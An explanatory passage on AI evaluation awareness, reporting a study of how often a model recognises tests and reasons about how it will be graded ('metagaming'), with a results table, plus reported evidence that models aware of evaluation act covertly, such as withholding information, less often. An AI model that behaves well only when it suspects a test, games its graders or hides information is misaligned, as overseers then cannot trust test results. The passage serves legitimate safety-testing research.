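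Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are. They gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected its behaviour was being tested, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade it.

| Source of the records | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions being tested | Metagaming |
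|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.03% |

The first column shows only that the model can tell the records apart when asked, not that it did so while working. The other columns are more relevant, but a model might recognise a test without writing that down. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. Models that showed awareness of being evaluated were less likely to act covertly, for instance by withholding relevant information.

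Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues that reveal a test, but ordinary conversations seldom give a model a chance to do serious harm. Testers have to construct situations that do, and those are the situations models most easily recognise as tests. Good behaviour in them is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave in the same situations in real use, unless the testers can also show that the model didn't recognise the test or that recognising it made no difference.

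Testers can be wrong about the environment too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had allowed its models to reach real organisations. Before starting a test, anyone testing an agent that can act on other systems needs evidence that the test is isolated.
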